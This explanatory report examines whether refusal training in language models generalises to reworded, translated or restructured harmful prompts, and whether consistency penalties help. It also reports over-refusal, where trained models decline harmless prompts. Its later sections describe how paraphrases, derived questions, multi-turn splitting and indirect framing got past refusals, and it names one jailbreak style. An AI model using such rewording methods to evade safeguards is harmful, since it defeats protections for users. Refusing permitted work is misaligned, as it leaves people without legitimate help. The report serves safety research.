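# Whether refusal training generalises when semantically similar prompts are made to receive similar responses

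## Refusal training and the assumption that similar prompts deserve similar responses

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. After its initial training on very large amounts of text, a model will often comply with such requests. Developers therefore show it harmful prompts together with the responses they want, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it refuses. No collection of prompts covers everything users will type, so the value of the training depends on how the model responds to prompts that were not in the training data, which may differ from it in wording, framing, language or subject.

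One proposed way to extend refusals to unseen prompts is to train the model to respond similarly to prompts with similar meanings. If it already refuses to explain how to forge a passport, penalising inconsistent responses should make it refuse the same request in slang, in Swahili or inside a role-play. Whether this works depends on how similarity is defined and on whether prompts similar to a harmful one are also harmful.

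### How a model learns to refuse

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair prompts x with target responses y and change the weights θ to lower −log p_θ(y | x), where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The target is a refusal for a harmful prompt and a helpful answer for a harmless one. Preference training comes next, using examples that each contain one prompt and two responses. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes safety training in which the preferred response is a refusal and the other complies. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own responses and training favours those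 that score well.

Safety examples make up a small share of this training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models with a published recipe, lists three safety sources in the SFT data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Together they contain 89,642 prompts, about 4% of the 2.27 million total. The 200,000 preference examples include 11,881 safety prompts, but these are not designed to contrast refusal with compliance. The preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, whatever the subject.

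Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect stage by stage on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. On SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, an automated judge found unsafe final answers to 39.0% of prompts before post-training and 3.0% after SFT in the non-reasoning branch. DPO raised the rate, reinforcement learning partly reversed the increase, and the finished model's rate was 3.9%. On another set, AILuminate, the corresponding rates were 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% for the finished model.

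Ordinary refusal training thus seems to generalise to many new prompts without any special method, provided that the test prompts really were new, which is hard to guarantee. The Olmo developers removed training items that matched their own evaluation sets, counting a match when at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences recurred. A paraphrase of a test prompt would pass this filter.

The underlying difficulty is that examples do not determine a rule. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a training set fixes behaviour only on the narrow slice of inputs it contains, and that infinitely many functions agree on that slice but differ elsewhere. Suppose that every training prompt about false passports happens to contain the word "forge". A model that refuses help with false documents and a model that refuses any prompt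 containing "forge" would both fit the data perfectly, but they would respond differently to "make me a passport that isn't real" and to a blacksmith's question about how to forge a hinge.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) expresses this ambiguity as φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x), where φ_sem is a prompt's intent and φ_surf is its surface wording. The equation is a way of thinking about the problem and doesn't imply that a network keeps the two parts separate. Training rewards the model for relying on either part as long as they occur together, so the model may also refuse harmless prompts that contain the same surface pattern.

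OpenAI reported a real case of the opposite failure. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, two prompts that sought identical technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering calculation and refused the one that read more like a request for instructions. Yuan and colleagues attribute this brittleness to training that focuses on the prompt's apparent intent. For GPT-5, they changed the training target by rewarding the product of the response's safety and helpfulness scores, so that a partial, harmless answer can earn more than a bare refusal. Consistency methods instead keep refusal as the target and try to extend it to more prompts.

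### The smoothness assumption

The idea that nearby inputs should receive similar outputs is much older than language models. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of a textbook, states the smoothness assumption: if two inputs are close, their outputs should be close too. According to the chapter, without such an assumption no finite training set would permit generalisation to unseen cases.

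Semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, needs a slightly different version of this assumption. Two inputs should share an output if they are close and lie in a region where data are dense. Distant inputs should also share a label if a path through dense data links them, so the boundary between classes should run where data are sparse. The textbook's example is handwriting. A shape halfway between a 0 and a 1 is a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes, so a boundary there misclassifies few digits. Harmful and harmless requests may not be separated by a similar gap, and prompts with opposite labels can be very close to each other. According to the chapter, unlabelled data can also make predictions worse when their distribution carries little information about the labels.

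Much therefore depends on how "close" is defined, as *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) points out. It may mean a small straight-line distance or membership of the same cluster, and two points can be close under one definition but not the other. Graph methods make the choice explicit by treating each example as a node and giving the edge between nodes i and j a weight w_ij that grows with their similarity. Zhou, Lal and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with local and global consistency*, sought a classifier that is sufficiently smooth over the structure of labelled and unlabelled points together. *A Sampling Theory Perspective of Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) describes a standard penalty for lack of smoothness, which in its simplest form is the sum of w_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all edges, where f_i is the label score at node i. The same difference in scores therefore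 adds more to the penalty when the edge has a larger weight.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, applied the principle to text classification with neural networks. They paraphrased unlabelled texts by translating them from English into French and back, and penalised the model for assigning different class probabilities to a text and its paraphrase. They added this penalty to the usual loss on labelled texts, mostly with a weight λ of 1. On IMDb film reviews, a model trained on 20 labelled examples plus unlabelled reviews had an error rate of 4.20%, lower than that of the previous best model, which was trained on 25,000 labelled examples.

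Their explanation of why this works is useful for refusals. Draw a graph in which an edge joins two texts whenever the rewriting operation can turn one into the other. If rewriting never changes the correct label, every connected component of the graph has a single label, and one labelled example is enough to settle the whole component. Training on rewritten copies of the labelled examples alone would reach only their direct neighbours; the consistency penalty on unlabelled texts passes the label on from neighbour to neighbour. With m labelled examples, the probability of being unable to infer the label of a new text is

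Σᵢ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)^m

where Pᵢ is the probability that a labelled example falls in component i. If one kind of harmful request accounts for 1% of the labelled draws, 100 examples miss it entirely with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A consistency penalty does nothing for a component that the labelled examples missed. Paraphrase training can, on this account, spread a refusal across rewordings of a request, but a subject with no refused example in its component stays as it was. And if a single faulty rewrite joins a harmful component to a harmless one, labels can leak across.

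### The general objective

The methods in the following sections differ a good deal in detail, but most of them are versions of one formula:

L(θ) = L_refusal(θ) + λ Σ w(x, x′) · D(f(x), f(x′))

The sum runs over a chosen set of prompt pairs, and the symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the model's weights, and L(θ) is the total that training tries to make small.
- L_refusal(θ) is the ordinary loss from SFT or preference training, on prompts with known target responses.
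- x and x′ are the two prompts of a pair. Neither needs a label.
- f(x) is whatever should stay the same across the pair: the probabilities of the response's words, a single refusal score, or the activations inside the network.
- D measures how far apart f(x) and f(x′) are, and equals zero when they coincide.
- w(x, x′) is zero or positive and sets how much the pair counts.
- λ is zero or positive and sets how much consistency counts against the ordinary loss.

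The second term is consistency regularisation. In the film-review experiment, f(x) is a set of class probabilities, every sampled pair has the same weight, and D can be taken as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Xie and colleagues wrote their penalty with a related measure, cross-entropy, which is usually above zero even for identical distributions. Because they held the prediction on the original text fixed, the two measures differ only by an amount that does not affect the weight updates. Irpan and colleagues say their method derives from consistency regularisation, and they apply it to pairs made up of a plain request and the same request inside a wrapper, such as a role-play frame.

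D compares the two outputs only with each other, so it does not penalise a model that refuses every prompt or one that refuses none. Any information about which prompts deserve refusal has to come from L_refusal or from the choice of pairs.

### Equivalent prompts and similar prompts

Two prompts are semantically equivalent if they ask for the same thing in different words, form or language. They are semantically similar if some measure puts them close together, whether or not they ask for the same thing. The usual measure is the distance between embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts. If A asks for the same thing as B, and B for the same thing as C, then A asks for the same thing as C, but similarity doesn't carry over in this way. A question about picking a neighbour's lock unnoticed is similar to one about picking one's own lock, which is similar to one about how locks work,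 yet there is a reason to refuse the first question and not the last.

Pairs meant to be equivalent are made by rewriting, for example by paraphrasing, translating or adding a wrapper. Their weakness is that some rewrites can change the meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) study classifiers that score responses for safety. They had a language model rephrase each response and then discard the rewordings that altered its meaning. On a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, the model was over 90% precise for highly similar pairs, which is good but leaves room for errors.

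Rewording may be more likely to change the meaning of a harmful prompt than of an ordinary sentence, because the harm may depend on a single phrase. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) cut such phrases out of prompts, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. Safety experts fluent in the languages endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. These figures show how unreliable an intended label can be after automatic rewriting, but the rewrites are not strict paraphrases, and the figures do not estimate how often a paraphraser fails.

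Embedding distance needs no rewriting model. It can link prompts that users actually wrote, so it could cover subjects for which nobody thought to write a paraphrase. But it can also link prompts that make different requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) contains pairs that name the same event or institution, where one prompt asks for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy. Evidence also suggests that refusals already spread to similar prompts without any added penalty. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts harmless fragments from harmful training prompts and finds that the harmless test queries a model rejects lie closer to those fragments than the ones it accepts. A penalty with embedding-based weights would strengthen that tendency whether the similar prompts are harmful or harmless.

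### Pulling a neighbour towards a refusal

A small calculation shows what the penalty does. Let a refusal score of 1 mean that the model certainly refuses and 0 that it certainly complies. A seed prompt, already refused in training, has a score of 1. A neighbouring prompt starts at p₀ = 0.2, and training chooses its new score p by minimising

(p − p₀)² + λ(p − 1)²

The first term resists change and the second pulls towards the seed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

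p = (p₀ + λ)/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1 the neighbour's score ends at 1.2/2 = 0.6, so a model that refuses whenever the score exceeds 0.5 now refuses the neighbour. The score p reaches that threshold at λ = 0.6. If the pair has a weight w, λw replaces λ.

This calculation has no term for harm. Raising the neighbour's score from 0.2 to 0.6 repairs a failure if the neighbour is a paraphrase of the seed, but creates an over-refusal if it is a harmless question on the same topic with the same starting score and weight. Training needs something more, such as a label, to distinguish the two cases. Adding a term μp², which pulls a known harmless prompt towards 0, changes the solution to (p₀ + λ)/(1 + λ + μ). At λ = 1, any μ above 0.4 keeps the prompt below the threshold.

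The result also depends on keeping the seed's score q fixed. If q can move too, training minimises (p − 0.2)² + (q − 1)² + λ(p − q)². At λ = 1, the neighbour's score then rises only to about 0.47, while the seed's falls to about 0.73, so the scores move closer partly by weakening a correct refusal. Xie and colleagues avoid this by holding one side of each pair fixed as the target, as do Irpan and colleagues in their method for activations. The arithmetic is a simplification, because a real model shares its weights across all prompts and an update for one pair shifts the scores of others.

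### Measuring whether refusals generalise

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful response. A model can give a safe partial answer without refusing, so the attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. The attack success rate also depends on who judges the responses and what text the judge sees. Latif and colleagues score a model's visible reasoning separately from its final answer, because the reasoning can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal. They also warn against comparing absolute rates from different judges.

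Over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses, so it depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Harmless prompts that share words or a topic with harmful ones will expose over-refusal that requests for recipes or holiday plans seldom reveal.

Label flip rate applies to guard models, which are separate classifiers that score prompts or responses for safety. Pinneri and Louizos define it as the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. The rate therefore depends on how many paraphrases each text has. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, ten paraphrases per text would produce a flip rate of about 40%. A low rate also doesn't show that a guard is accurate, since a guard that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero.

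A low attack success rate does not by itself show that refusal training has generalised. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero on every unseen prompt in every language, yet it has learned nothing about harm. Neuwinger and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On translated prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, its attack success rate was 0.4%, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, had the same attack success rate and refused only 3.5%. Some of those counterparts may deserve a refusal, given the experts' doubts about the harmless labels, but both models were tested on the same prompts, so the labels are unlikely to explain the gap. Better generalisation means a lower attack success rate on unseen harmful prompts without a matching rise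 in refusals of their harmless counterparts.

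## How far refusal spreads from 47 training prompts

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, trained three models without a consistency penalty to refuse 47 jailbreaks, prompts written to get past refusal training. They measured how often the models refused 2,999 other jailbreaks at varying distances from the 47. Refusals rose sharply on average but were less common for jailbreaks farther from the 47, though it is less clear that distance itself is the reason.

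### The experiment

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix W now multiplies it by W + BA (up to a fixed scaling factor), where B has few columns and A has few rows. At rank 1, the lowest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each model was trained on 1,600 examples, counting repeats, so each of the 47 prompts appeared about 34 times.

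The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset with more than 80,000 harmful jailbreaks. To find training prompts with many close neighbours, Wang and colleagues divided the dataset into eight clusters by embedding and took from each cluster the prompt whose 50 nearest neighbours lay closest. They did this with two kinds of embedding for each of the three models, which gave 48 picks, or 47 after removing a duplicate. These prompts cover at least eight kinds of harm, including cyber-attacks and self-harm.

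For a test prompt x, the distance to the training set D is the distance to its nearest member:

z(x) = min ‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖ over all s in D

φ is an embedding taken from the model's internal states before tuning, and the distances are rescaled so that the nearest test prompt is at 0 and the farthest is at 1. The main results use three versions of φ. The last-token version takes the final layer's state at the end of the prompt, and the mean version averages that layer's states over the whole prompt. The spectral version averages the states across layers and keeps the single direction that best accounts for them.

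Each model answered every test prompt ten times before tuning and ten times after. A larger model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, labelled each reply as refusing, complying or ambiguous, with lectures and changes of subject counting as refusals. The analysis leaves out the ambiguous replies.

### Refusal rates near and far

The table gives the average refusal rate over all test prompts before and after tuning, then the post-tuning rates for test prompts near to and far from the training prompts.

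| Model | Average before | Average after | Near / far, spectral | Near / far, last token | Near / far, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% / 22% | 89% / 49% | 93% / 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% / 57% | 90% / 68% | 86% / 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% / 26% | 80% / 46% | 74% / 44% |

The near and far figures come from a fitted curve that is flat up to one distance, changes linearly up to a second, and is flat beyond that. With spectral embeddings, Llama's decline runs from 0.04 to 0.47 on the rescaled axis, and Qwen's from 0.20 to 0.37. The gap between near and far is much larger with spectral embeddings than with the other two embeddings, so the apparent strength of the effect depends on how distance is measured.

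The averages overstate how well the models would refuse a jailbreak picked at random from the dataset. Wang and colleagues chose 2,615 of the 2,999 test prompts (87%) because they were close to the training prompts under some embedding, and the other 384 at random. The training prompts also came from crowded parts of the dataset, where refusal can spread to many nearby prompts.

A bigger problem for the interpretation is that Wang and colleagues fit their curves to the refusal rate after tuning, not to the change in that rate. If a model already refused nearby prompts more often than distant ones, some of the slope was there before training. The paper plots the untuned models' refusal rates against distance but tabulates only their averages. Llama's far rate of 22% and Qwen's of 26% are slightly below those models' untuned averages, so tuning may have had little effect on the farthest prompts.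 Mistral's far rate of 57% is nearly five times its untuned average, so its refusals probably spread far from the training prompts.

The tuning did little damage elsewhere. Accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, moved by no more than 2 percentage points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 5% on Wikipedia articles. The models refused at most 1 of 30 harmless requests. That last check is weak because one refusal in 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 17%, and the requests were ordinary ones without the jailbreaks' elaborate framing.

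### Each training prompt as the centre of a ball

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment to support a model of refusal training as a repeated game. In each round an evaluator sends a jailbreak. The developer adds it to the training set, along with rewritten copies if it likes, and trains again. Each training prompt s protects a ball B(s, ε), meaning every prompt less than ε away from s, and the model refuses whatever falls inside at least one ball:

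V_ε(D) = ⋃ B(s, ε) over all s in D

In the simplest version, prompts are points on a circle of circumference 1, and rewriting a prompt moves it a fixed distance around the circle. The evaluator moves in steps of 1/p and the developer in steps of 1/q. With p = 5 and q = 3, the evaluator sends the points 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 in turn. In each round, the developer can choose a shift of 1/3 or 2/3 and apply it to copies of as many of its prompts as it wants.

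None of the shifted copies exactly matches a point the evaluator will use. The smallest gap is 1/15, between 1/3 and 2/5 (in general, it is gcd(p, q)/pq). If ε is below 1/15, the copies don't help, and the developer must receive all five jailbreaks to cover them, which takes five rounds.

At ε = 0.08, which is slightly more than 1/15, the copies start to help. The paper's example ends after three rounds:

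1. The evaluator sends 0, which gets through, and the developer adds it to the training set.
2. The evaluator sends 1/5, which also gets through. The developer adds it and shifts both prompts by 2/3. The copies land on 2/3 and 13/15, each 1/15 away from a future jailbreak, so 3/5 and 4/5 are now covered.
3. The evaluator sends 2/5, the only point left uncovered. The developer adds it, and no jailbreak on the list works any more.

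The developer could finish in two rounds by shifting a copy of 0 by 1/3 in the first round, which would cover 2/5 in advance. When ε exceeds 2/15, a developer allowed to add every shifted copy at once needs only the first jailbreak.

The developer's step matters as well as the size of ε. If it were also 1/5, the developer's copies would land exactly on the evaluator's points, and one jailbreak with all its copies would cover the circle however small ε was. In these terms, developers who train on paraphrases or wrapped requests are betting that their rewrites match the ones attackers will try.

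The measured curves resemble this model only loosely. In the model, refusal stops abruptly at distance ε, whereas Llama's refusal rate falls gradually over almost half the range of distances, and Mistral refuses most of the farthest prompts. How far refusal spreads also depends on the amount of training. Across shorter and longer runs, Mistral's average gain ranged from about 2 to 74 percentage points. Using a single ε for a given language model and set of prompts is therefore a simplification.

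It is also unclear whether real rewrites behave like steps round a circle, which can be undone and combined. Wang and colleagues tested operations such as rephrasing a prompt as a direct question. In embeddings from the first layer, a change of scale plus a fixed shift accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the rewritten prompts, and undoing a rewrite moved the prompt in nearly the opposite direction. This relation broke down in the last-token embeddings for at least one pair of operations in each of the three tuned models. Last-token embeddings are one of the three kinds used to measure distance in the refusal experiment.

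### Distance or style

Prompts with similar embeddings may share a topic, a format, a length or a jailbreak technique. A seminar talk on the experiment (Wang, 2026, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*) included an example labelled by its style, "structured-JSON authority-laundering". The prompt asks for help probing government financial databases for weaknesses, and is laid out as data fields with a hacker character and a public-spirited justification. A model trained to refuse it might learn to refuse attacks on financial systems, requests laid out as data fields, or anything involving a fictional hacker. Any of these would increase refusals of prompts with similar embeddings.

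Test prompts that vary style and subject separately, such as the same request in a new style and a different request in the old one, would show which of the two triggers refusal. Harmless requests in the old style would be the most informative, since a model that refuses those has learned to refuse the style. The experiment also does not settle whether the embeddings encode harm at all.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh et al., 2025) gives a reason to take jailbreak technique seriously as a rival explanation. It hypothesises that new jailbreaks are not fundamentally new, and it treats robustness as generalisation across a space of "adversarial skills". If this is right, a jailbreak could lie far from every training prompt in embedding space and still use a familiar technique. Distance would then predict refusal only to the extent that it correlates with technique.

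Wang and colleagues report six tuning runs, three at rank 1 and three at rank 2, each with three embeddings. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the fitted refusal rate is clearly lower at the far end of the distance range. But all six runs use the same 47 prompts and the same random seed, and a different 47 prompts might produce a different curve. The statistical model also treats the ten replies to each prompt as independent once distance is known. Replies to the same prompt tend to agree for reasons unrelated to distance, so the reported probabilities are too close to certainty.

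The three models had also been through instruction training and already refused some jailbreaks. The 47 prompts may have extended an existing tendency to refuse to cover disguised requests, which is easier than teaching a model to refuse in the first place. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a single safety example restored refusals in models that had become compliant after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Attack success rates differed by only 1–2% depending on which model had written the example. If one example can restore the tendency to refuse, it must have survived in the weights in some form, so this result is weak evidence of how far refusal would spread from 47 prompts in a model that had never learned to refuse.

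### Narrow and varied training sets

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a model much closer to that condition. They trained Mistral 7B only to be helpful, and it then gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of the harmful test prompts. Next they fine-tuned copies of it, each on 500 helpfulness examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. From these narrower sets, they removed any examples that also fell under a designated held-out category. Another model had written the target responses using one of four sets of ethical principles.

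Every narrow model became much safer on HarmBench. Even the weakest, trained on harassment, gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. But the narrow models were less safe than their counterparts trained on the same number of varied examples. This partly agrees with Wang and colleagues, since refusals weakened outside the training subject, but they still spread to quite different subjects. However, category is only a rough measure of how different prompts are, and HarmBench contains only harmful requests.

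*Safety for Whom?* also covers harmless prompts, and its results are much less encouraging because refusals spread far beyond politics to many harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. It describes a Qwen3-8B model trained to refuse about 40,000 prompts seeking political manipulation or propaganda, with no harmless prompts in the mix. After four passes through the data, the model's average rate of unsafe responses on three general sets of harmful prompts had fallen from 26.26% to 0.14%. Its refusal rate on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, had risen from 2% to 74%.

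That run used roughly 100 times as many training examples, counting repeats, as the experiment with 47 prompts. The two results may therefore be compatible, if light tuning leaves responses to distant prompts largely unchanged while heavy tuning on refusals alone increases refusals for nearly all prompts. This is a guess, because the models, data and LoRA settings also differ. It fits the account in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which attributes the spread of refusals among harmful prompts to their high similarity to one another during training.

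Variety in the training prompts seems to give a better trade-off than quantity. ThinkSafe, the method that *Safety for Whom?* adapts, trains the same model on harmful prompts of many kinds. Its published unsafe-response rates on the same three sets average 5.6%, with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. The comparison is imperfect because the two training procedures differ in other ways and the test prompts may not be identical. *SafeSwitch* (2025) also suggests that variety helps. It uses a refusal head, a trained component that steers a model towards refusing. A head trained on two sets of harmful requests did best. Of the heads trained on one set, the one trained on SORRY-Bench transferred better, which *SafeSwitch* attributes to that set's wider variety of requests. With only two sets to compare, variety is hard to separate from difficulty or quality.

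Developers can also generate varied examples from a few originals, as in the circle game. *Rapid Response* (2024) multiplied a handful of observed jailbreaks into many variants and fine-tuned a guard model on them. This substantially lowered the attack success rate, including for jailbreaks unlike those observed, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. According to the paper, much of this generalisation came from multiplying the examples. However, a guard model only has to classify a prompt, so the result may not carry over to a chat model that must also answer it.

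## Whether refusals survive rewording

In the experiment with 47 training prompts, most of the test jailbreaks made different requests from the training prompts. A narrower test changes only the wording of a request. Models with ordinary refusal training and no consistency penalty usually refuse rewordings of requests they already refuse. But the wording that gets a model to comply varies between requests, so testing several wordings of each request finds more failures than testing one. Rewording also makes models refuse some harmless prompts they would otherwise answer. The size of both effects is uncertain because a faulty rewrite can change the request itself, making a sensible response to the new request look like a failure.

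### Natural prompts related to a refused request

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started from 100 harmful requests, or seeds, in a public test set called JailbreakBench. They looked for ordinary-sounding questions near each seed, without the role-play or strings of odd characters that many jailbreaks contain. They counted a natural prompt x′ as related to a seed x if

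1 − cos(Enc(x), Enc(x′)) < ε

where Enc(x) is the embedding of x, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

They generated about 1,000 questions per seed in each of two ways. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrased the seed. In the second, a model without safety training answered the seed many times, and GPT-4o wrote questions that would lead to each harmful answer.

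Questions of the second kind are related to the seed but often not equivalent to it, because a long answer covers many details and a question may be about only one of them. For example, one seed was a request for a social-media post explaining how to bribe a university official, and a question derived from it was about the role of one kind of go-between. A model can answer that question without writing the post, and a reporter might have reason to ask it.

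GPT-4o gave no harmful responses to the seeds, but for 89% of them at least one derived question drew a harmful response, and for 67% at least one paraphrase did. In a separate test of GPT-4, where a question counted only if it drew a harmful response in at least three of four attempts, the figures were 82% and 41%.

These rates are high partly because each seed had about 1,000 chances to fail. On average, only 36 derived questions per seed (3.6%) and 22 paraphrases (2.2%) succeeded against GPT-4o. If a seed counts as broken only after ten successes, the rates fall to 68% for derived questions and 38% for paraphrases. If it takes 100 successes, they fall to 8% and 6%. In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk on this work, Addepalli concludes that safety training generalises "partly, but not completely". The summary published with the talk wrongly states that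 GPT-4 complied with over 90% of reworded harmful requests, confusing the share of seeds with the share of questions.

Counting a single success in 1,000 also makes the result sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged an average of one safe response in 1,000, a model that gave 1,000 safe responses to a seed would have a 63% chance of appearing to fail on it. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this experiment, wrongly flagged 10.5% of the safe examples in a test set labelled by humans. Plain refusals are probably easier to recognise than those examples, but the averages and the higher thresholds are still more informative than the rates based on a single success.

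Paraphrases succeeded about twice as often as derived questions against GPT-3.5, which had already given harmful responses to 29% of the seeds. Derived questions succeeded more often than paraphrases against the three models that gave no harmful responses to the seeds. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that these newer models had been trained on the seeds. If so, the training carried over to paraphrases better than to other questions on the same subject, which fits the decline in refusals with distance that Wang and colleagues measured.

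### The same request in a different structure

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, set a stricter standard for which prompts belong together. Two inputs are equivalent if they meet two conditions:

1. They convey the same core meaning, as shown either by similar embeddings or by a clearly specified transformation that reasonably preserves meaning.
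2. They are equally harmful, so a classifier that labels inputs safe or unsafe should give them the same label.

Suppose a rule M pairs each input in one set with an equivalent input in another. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to either input in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. Before counting the questions that Addepalli and colleagues derived from answers as such pairs, researchers would need to check that the inputs are equivalent and that this guarantee holds.

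Broomfield and colleagues compared requests sent in one message with the same requests split over several turns, and text in one image with text spread over several images. They also varied the language. Their multi-turn dataset contains 4,136 harmful instructions in six versions each (24,816 examples). They found that safety depended on structure in models from several developers. Splitting a text barely changes its words, so bad paraphrasing probably doesn't explain those differences. However, some versions encode words with a cipher, and the scoring gives zero both to a refusal and to a failure to decode the request, so a model could look safe on those versions because it did not understand them.

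The proposed defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, leaves the protected model's weights unchanged. A rewriter model, C, turns the whole input, including any images, into a plain English instruction that states the input's core intent. The system checks whether the protected model refuses this instruction. In the notation of the general objective, the guardrail replaces x and x′ with C(x) and C(x′). If these are the same text, x and x′ receive the same verdict without any consistency training.

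Broomfield and colleagues report that the guardrail significantly improved refusals of harmful inputs without over-refusing harmless ones. The guardrail depends on the rewriter keeping what makes a request harmful. If the rewriter leaves out a dangerous detail, the request gets through, and if it exaggerates the intent of a harmless request, it may cause an over-refusal. They therefore recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the protected model.

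### One request in five surface forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, controlled for more of these problems. They took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, another public set, and prepared four new versions of each:

- **Paraphrase:** Google Translate converted the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back into English.
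- **Translation:** Google Translate converted it into Chinese.
- **Mixed language:** a program replaced the noun phrases of the English sentence with Chinese ones.
- **Indirect framing:** DeepSeek-V3, a language model, turned the request into an indirect or hypothetical question.

Every version was written in advance, so all the models received identical text. A model that is bad at rewriting may look safe if a test asks it to translate or rephrase the request itself. Each model answered each prompt at temperature 0, which makes responses most repeatable, with a limit of 256 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no model in the test, judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it gave practically useful harmful content.

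Each cell in the first five rows gives the refusal rate, then the rate of unsafe responses. The last row gives the share of requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one of the five forms.

| Form | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2% / 7.6% | 90.8% / 5.4% | 80.0% / 15.1% | 71.4% / 14.9% | 77.3% / 18.9% |
| Paraphrase | 87.6% / 7.3% | 88.4% / 7.0% | 77.8% / 13.2% | 71.6% / 14.3% | 78.9% / 13.8% |
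| Chinese translation | 80.8% / 13.5% | 88.6% / 6.2% | 72.4% / 15.1% | 58.6% / 7.8% | 75.4% / 20.0% |
| Mixed language | 89.2% / 7.3% | 91.6% / 4.3% | 76.8% / 15.1% | 63.2% / 6.5% | 76.5% / 19.2% |
| Indirect framing | 85.4% / 8.4% | 87.6% / 6.2% | 70.5% / 10.8% | 61.6% / 7.3% | 85.7% / 6.8% |
| Unsafe in any form | 16.8% | 12.4% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 25.1% |

No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each new form with the original for each model. Six of the 20 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Five were falls in unsafe responses, and the other was a rise for GPT-4o-mini on Chinese translations. The tests had little statistical power, so they could have missed moderate effects.

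A drop in refusals did not always come with a rise in unsafe responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese translations, but its unsafe rate fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. More of its responses to the translations were neither refusals nor useful to someone planning harm. The token limit may be part of the reason, since it can cut off a long response before the harmful detail appears.

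The average for each form doesn't show how often rewording a request changes the result. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe response in their original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. The share of requests that got an unsafe response in any form was 1.3 to 2.3 times the share that got one in the original wording.

Some increase is inevitable, because extra attempts can only add failures. To see how much came from chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe in either model, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording. Random variation in the responses therefore probably doesn't explain the new failures.

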